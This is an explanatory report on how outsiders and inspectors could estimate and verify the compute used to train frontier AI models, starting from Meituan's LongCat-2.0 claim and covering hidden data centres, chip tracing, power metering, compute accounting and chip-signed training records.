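In mid-2026 the Chinese delivery company Meituan said it had trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on Chinese chips, a claim that outsiders could partly test. According to Caixin's *Meituan Open-Sources 1.6-Trillion-Parameter AI Model Built on Chinese Chips* (2026), Meituan used a cluster of 50,000 of these chips and released the model for free commercial use on 6 July. Meituan was boasting, so the worry was that it had overstated what the chips did.

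In Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the model card, the company reports about 48 billion active parameters, more than 35 trillion pre-training tokens and "millions of accelerator-days", an accelerator being an AI chip. The model formula gives:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Outsiders can check most of this without trusting Meituan. They can examine the design in the published files and replace the company's token count with 30 trillion, a reasonable guess for a 2026 model. That gives 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, probably accurate to within a factor of 3, which is as good as Epoch AI's most accurate class of estimates.

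Cunningham then tested whether 50,000 Chinese chips could do that much work. Meituan had not named the chip but had said that each had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB. That excludes Huawei's Ascend 910C, with 128 GB, and the newer 950 series. The description fits the older 910B, which has 64 GB, or a comparable chip from another Chinese company.

For utilisation, Cunningham borrowed the 30 per cent that Huawei had reported for a run on about 6,000 of its chips. Cunningham also guessed that, because of crashes and restarts, the chips would make progress for only 40 to 75 per cent of the run. The main estimate was about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips.

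A rough calculation with Epoch AI's figures gives a similar result. If a 910B is about 0.35 times as fast as an H100, it performs about 9 × 10^18 FLOP a day at 30 per cent utilisation. The run would then take 1.1 million chip-days without interruptions and 1.5 to 2.8 million with them. "Millions of accelerator-days" best fits the upper part of that range.

Cunningham concludes that the account is feasible and consistent, but that outsiders can't verify parts of it, such as the claim that Meituan never had to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. Meituan did not disclose the length of the run, the utilisation or the failure rate. Disclosing any of these would have made the test harder to pass.

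The consistency is good evidence that a cluster like the one Meituan described could have trained the model, but much weaker evidence that one did. At 35 per cent utilisation, 10,000 of Nvidia's H800s could also have done the work in 33 days, and the finished model would look the same. Identifying the chip doesn't help, because the identification relies on Meituan's own remark about memory. Caixin reports that Huawei and two other Chinese chip makers confirmed their hardware supports the model, but that shows only that the model can run on their chips.

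Meituan's own wording also varies. xyzlabs points out in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* that the model card is worded more carefully than other accounts. The card describes the hardware as "AI ASIC superpods", meaning linked groups of specialised AI chips, and does not include the number 50,000 or the country where the chips were made.

Independent evidence about the chips would help more than another calculation. Estimates of Huawei's 910B output in 2024 range from 200,000 to 400,000 chips, so 50,000 would be an eighth to a quarter of that year's production. That is a large share for a delivery company, but not impossible. A supplier's sales records or a visit to the data centre could settle the question, but either would require cooperation.

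## What if the developer hides its work, and what would cooperation add?

Meituan wanted outsiders to believe its account and published the model's files for them to check. A developer that wanted to hide a training run would publish as little as it could, and might also change some of the evidence outsiders rely on. How far it could mislead them depends on the evidence, because changing a signal can cost anywhere from almost nothing to billions of dollars.

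### The cost of distorting each signal

A developer can easily change how often its model refuses questions, and this can have a large effect on a size estimate. Refusals probably explain why Li's line gave size estimates more than 20 times apart for two successive Claude models, though nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. Withholding token probabilities is also easy, and most providers have already withdrawn the feature that researchers used in 2024 to measure a model's width.

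Providers also control prices and response speed, but making a model look smaller costs them more than making it look larger. They can make it look larger just by raising the price or answering more slowly. A developer hiding compute would have to charge less or use more chips per customer, and it would pay for that on every token it sold.

Benchmark scores are harder to distort because a developer that lowers them is selling a worse product. The developer can avoid this tradeoff by not releasing the model. Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public products would miss a model that a company or government used only internally. Every method that depends on querying the model would then fail.

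Chip purchases leave records with both the buyer and the seller. At Epoch AI's 2024 prices, 100,000 H100s cost $2.5 billion to $3.2 billion, and a seller would have to falsify its accounts to hide a sale of that size. Auditors could check whether an organisation's cash flows add up. Baker and colleagues note that the organisation could forge the documents, but that forgery is harder when staff can safely report it.

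Gigawatt sites are the hardest to disguise. Epoch AI puts the typical cost at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, and a one-gigawatt site draws as much electricity as around a million American homes. The sites it tracked in 2025 take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt, which gives outsiders a long time to notice them.

The signals that are hardest to fake, such as buildings and chip purchases, show how much computing a developer could do but provide the least information about any particular run. Signals that describe the model are easier to fake. If a developer set out to deceive them, outsiders would mostly be left with an upper bound, which can be far above the compute of any single run.

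### Could a large data centre stay secret?

Epoch AI argues that large sites are discoverable because they need massive chillers, which are hard to hide. Without them, billions of dollars' worth of equipment would overheat. Baker and colleagues add that a large project needs many staff, and the more people who know about it, the harder it is to prevent a leak. An unusual site might not help, because staff at the few contractors able to build it could also talk.

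Koopmanschap and Barten (*How to Catch a GPU*, 2026) are much less optimistic about smaller sites. Citing earlier work, they say satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but might miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about a month and the American threshold of 10^26 in just under ten months. A patient developer could therefore cross either threshold at a site that satellites might miss.

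Even the 10 MW figure looks optimistic. It may hold for confirming that a suspected building is a data centre, but analysts usually need a lead to find even a very large data centre, and a developer working in secret would not give them that lead.

Outsiders also don't know who owns many of the chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and the other 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners. If 1 per cent of those 3.36 million were as fast as H100s and were in one hidden cluster, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and smuggled chips add to the uncertainty in China.

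Estimation is even harder in countries without public permits, because outsiders have few records to check the images against, as at Horinger. A government could also leave a secret site out of any local notices it publishes.

Much of this disagreement is about size. A secret gigawatt site seems very unlikely, but a secret 10 MW site seems quite feasible. Small sites will matter more over time because developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 54 MW of H100s. If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold a year, then about a year and a half later a 10 MW site could train an equally capable model in the same 90 days. Newer chips would make this possible sooner. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before other kinds of enforcement do.

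Their limit is a size, not a probability. A probability of detection would also depend on how many people knew about the project and how likely each was to reveal it:

chance that somebody reveals it = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^(number of people)

Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers list for well-known models, and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. The lists probably leave out others who would know about a secret project, such as construction and maintenance staff. The chances per person in this table are invented, and the 30-person project is hypothetical:

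| People who know | 0.1% chance each | 1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3% | 26% |
| 287 | 25% | 94% |
| 1,254 | 71% | almost 100% |

The formula is too optimistic because it treats each person's decision to speak as independent. A state could choose loyal staff, watch them closely and tell most of them very little, which would make all of them less likely to speak. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over some of the engineering, which would reduce the number of people a project needs.

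### What intelligence agencies and staff could add

Intelligence agencies can look for AI work that a developer hasn't announced. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that they first identify the people and organisations most likely to do forbidden work, then use informants and intercepted communications, as they have against secret weapons programmes. It warns that AI research looks harder to detect than those programmes, because data centres and chips are the only inputs with a notable physical footprint and research needs relatively few chips. A frontier training run needs far more chips, so agencies should have a better chance of finding one.

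An international inspectorate would probably depend on this work. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own efforts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would also have its treaty body rely mainly on member states for key intelligence, though it would not oblige them to spy. The body would have to keep that material secure enough that their agencies would share it.

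Other countries can't easily check an intelligence agency's evidence. An agency that explained how it knew about a site might lose its source, so a third country would have to take the accusation on trust. A public estimate is usually weaker evidence, but anybody can repeat the calculation.

With the developer's cooperation, staff could become a more dependable source. Baker and colleagues propose that developers send relevant employees on regular visits to an office that the inspectors control. A whistleblower would not stand out because all of these employees would go. Employees could also tell inspectors whether the parts of the developer's declaration that cover their own work are true. States could set this up without new technology, though nobody knows how well it would work against a government that had chosen its staff carefully.

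### Which unknowns would cooperation remove?

The table starts from the error factor of 4.5 for an outside estimate based on the power of a 100 MW site. It uses the same input ranges and removes one unknown after another:

| What the inspectors know | Remaining error factor |
|---|---|
| Outside evidence only | 4.5 |
| Also the number and type of chips | 4.1 |
| Also when the run started and ended | 3.5 |
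| Also which chips worked on it | 1.5 |
| Also the number format and the speed the chips reached | Close to 1 |

Counting the developer's chips improves the compute estimate only a little, while knowing which ones it used for the training run improves it much more. An error factor of 1.5 would be just good enough to catch a 2.5-fold understatement 95 per cent of the time, with 5 per cent false alarms. These figures assume that the inspectors' information is true, so most research on cooperative measures is about how to stop a developer from falsifying it.

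### Tracing chips from the factory

Inspectors could record each AI chip when it leaves the factory and check later that it is where its owner says it is. This would show how many chips exist and where they are, replacing estimates of chip sales, which are typically uncertain by a factor of 1.5.

Few companies make advanced AI chips or the parts and machines needed to produce them. Koopmanschap and Barten list three producers of the high-speed memory that AI chips need and one maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced processors. AI chips are also a tiny share of production. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of under 0.00025 per cent of all chips in 2023.

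Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. Suppose a company declares 100,000 chips at a site but has moved 2,000 of them elsewhere. If inspectors pick 150 serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one that is missing.

Scher and Thiergart think inspections of this kind could begin immediately if states allowed access. Inspectors would count the chips in known data centres and install cameras to make sure none left. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracing chips to searching for secret buildings, partly because developers can increasingly train one model across many small sites. A chip could also report its own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, but someone who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply.

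The main unsolved problem is the millions of chips that owners already have. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could perhaps confirm where many of them are after the fact. States would still have to search for the rest, including smuggled chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if tracing new chips worked, this search would matter only at the start of an agreement, because no new chips could reach hidden sites afterwards.

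### Power sensors

Electricity meters inside a data centre would show how much power its equipment uses, whereas images show only how much it could use. The meters could also show when a run started and stopped. A meter at the site's grid connection may not show this if the operator smooths the site's demand, so Baker and colleagues suggest measuring each server or even each chip.

Turning the readings into FLOP is harder:

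operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

The second term depends on the number format, the temperature, the cooling and the kind of work. While training Llama 3, Meta noticed that its chips' speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent over the day. The tests on A100 chips showed that even a perfect power record could, in the worst case, miss a lot of undeclared work.

Existing meters, one on each server's power supply, might be enough to count the hours that its chips were busy, but devices that both sides could trust would be harder to make. Baker and colleagues list sensor design, tamper-proof server enclosures and the prediction of each workload's power pattern as open problems. Rival states would probably have to agree on a single published design and take apart a random sample of devices to look for hidden functions. Measuring every chip could also take millions of sensors, since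 Nvidia was expected to ship 1.5 million to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. A sensor for each rack would be cheaper but less precise.

### Accounting for the chips' time

Compute accounting checks whether a developer's declared work adds up to everything its chips could have done. It would replace the two worst guesses in the outside method, the share of a site and the length of the run, and it would also cover the chips that served users. In the simplest version that Baker and colleagues describe, inspectors count the hours that the chips were active, then calculate how many of those hours the declared work explains:

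hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × utilisation)

Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B can be used to test compute accounting. At the 41 per cent utilisation that Meta's engineers measured, the declared 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP account for 26 million of the 30.84 million H100-hours. If Meta had declared only half its compute, 17.8 million hours, more than half the total, would have been unexplained. A developer with a ceiling on training compute has an incentive to understate a run, but compute accounting would reveal the understatement as unexplained chip-hours.

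The result depends heavily on the utilisation that inspectors assume. If they assume too low a figure, a developer that runs its chips more efficiently can hide extra work. If they assume 50 per cent, however, Llama's declared FLOP explain only 21.3 million GPU-hours, and the remaining 9.5 million would be enough for an undeclared run of 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. Ordinary hardware faults would make Meta look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help honest developers reach the assumed efficiency, and that developers might pay for the help because it would lower their power bills. They consider working out the best achievable utilisation for a given workload an open problem.

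A developer could also fill the gap by exaggerating its permitted work. To prevent this, inspectors would repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared training on computers both sides trusted and check that the results matched. Those computers would have to keep the developer's model and data secret. Researchers don't yet have reliable tests for code and data designed to fool the check.

Cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour, so the basic records exist, but there is no system for checking them. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most of the technical problems on their list had received little or no work, and that developers could probably get around the technical measures until that changed. The records would also have to be very precise for the largest companies. At the end of 2025, a 10 per cent error in the records of OpenAI's estimated fleet could have concealed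 five training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

Inspectors would not have to guess how a company divided some of its chips between inference and large training runs if those chips were connected in a way that prevented large runs. Scher and Thiergart propose connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the much larger flow of data needed for many groups to train one model. Scher and Thiergart expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code, though inspectors would have to make sure that nobody rewired the chips.

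### Records signed by the chips

A chip could also record its own work. Some chips already have secure boot, which lets them start only with approved software. That software could record which code and data produced a model and sign the record with a secret key stored in the chip, so that anyone could detect a forgery or a later change. Such a record would replace nearly everything outsiders now guess about a closed model, including its active parameters, training tokens and amount of reinforcement learning. O'Gara and colleagues, reporting on a 2024 workshop of hardware, AI and policy researchers, add that chips could report which other chips they were connected to, which would show whether a run used several sites.

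Developers keep these figures secret partly for commercial reasons, but a signed record would not have to reveal them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a small second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processors would combine their records into a single statement, for example that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP, without giving the exact number. An enclosure would erase its keys if somebody tried to open it.

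Parts of this already exist. Nvidia and other companies sell chips that can run a program in encrypted form and certify which program ran, and programmers have released a limited open-source tool for signed training records. The sealed enclosure is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but say early versions may have to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that developers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

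Security is the biggest obstacle, because the developer or state under inspection has the chips in its own building and may have years to attack them. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of these security features. O'Gara and colleagues list physical tampering by states and the protection of owners' private data among the problems that still need research. Engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.
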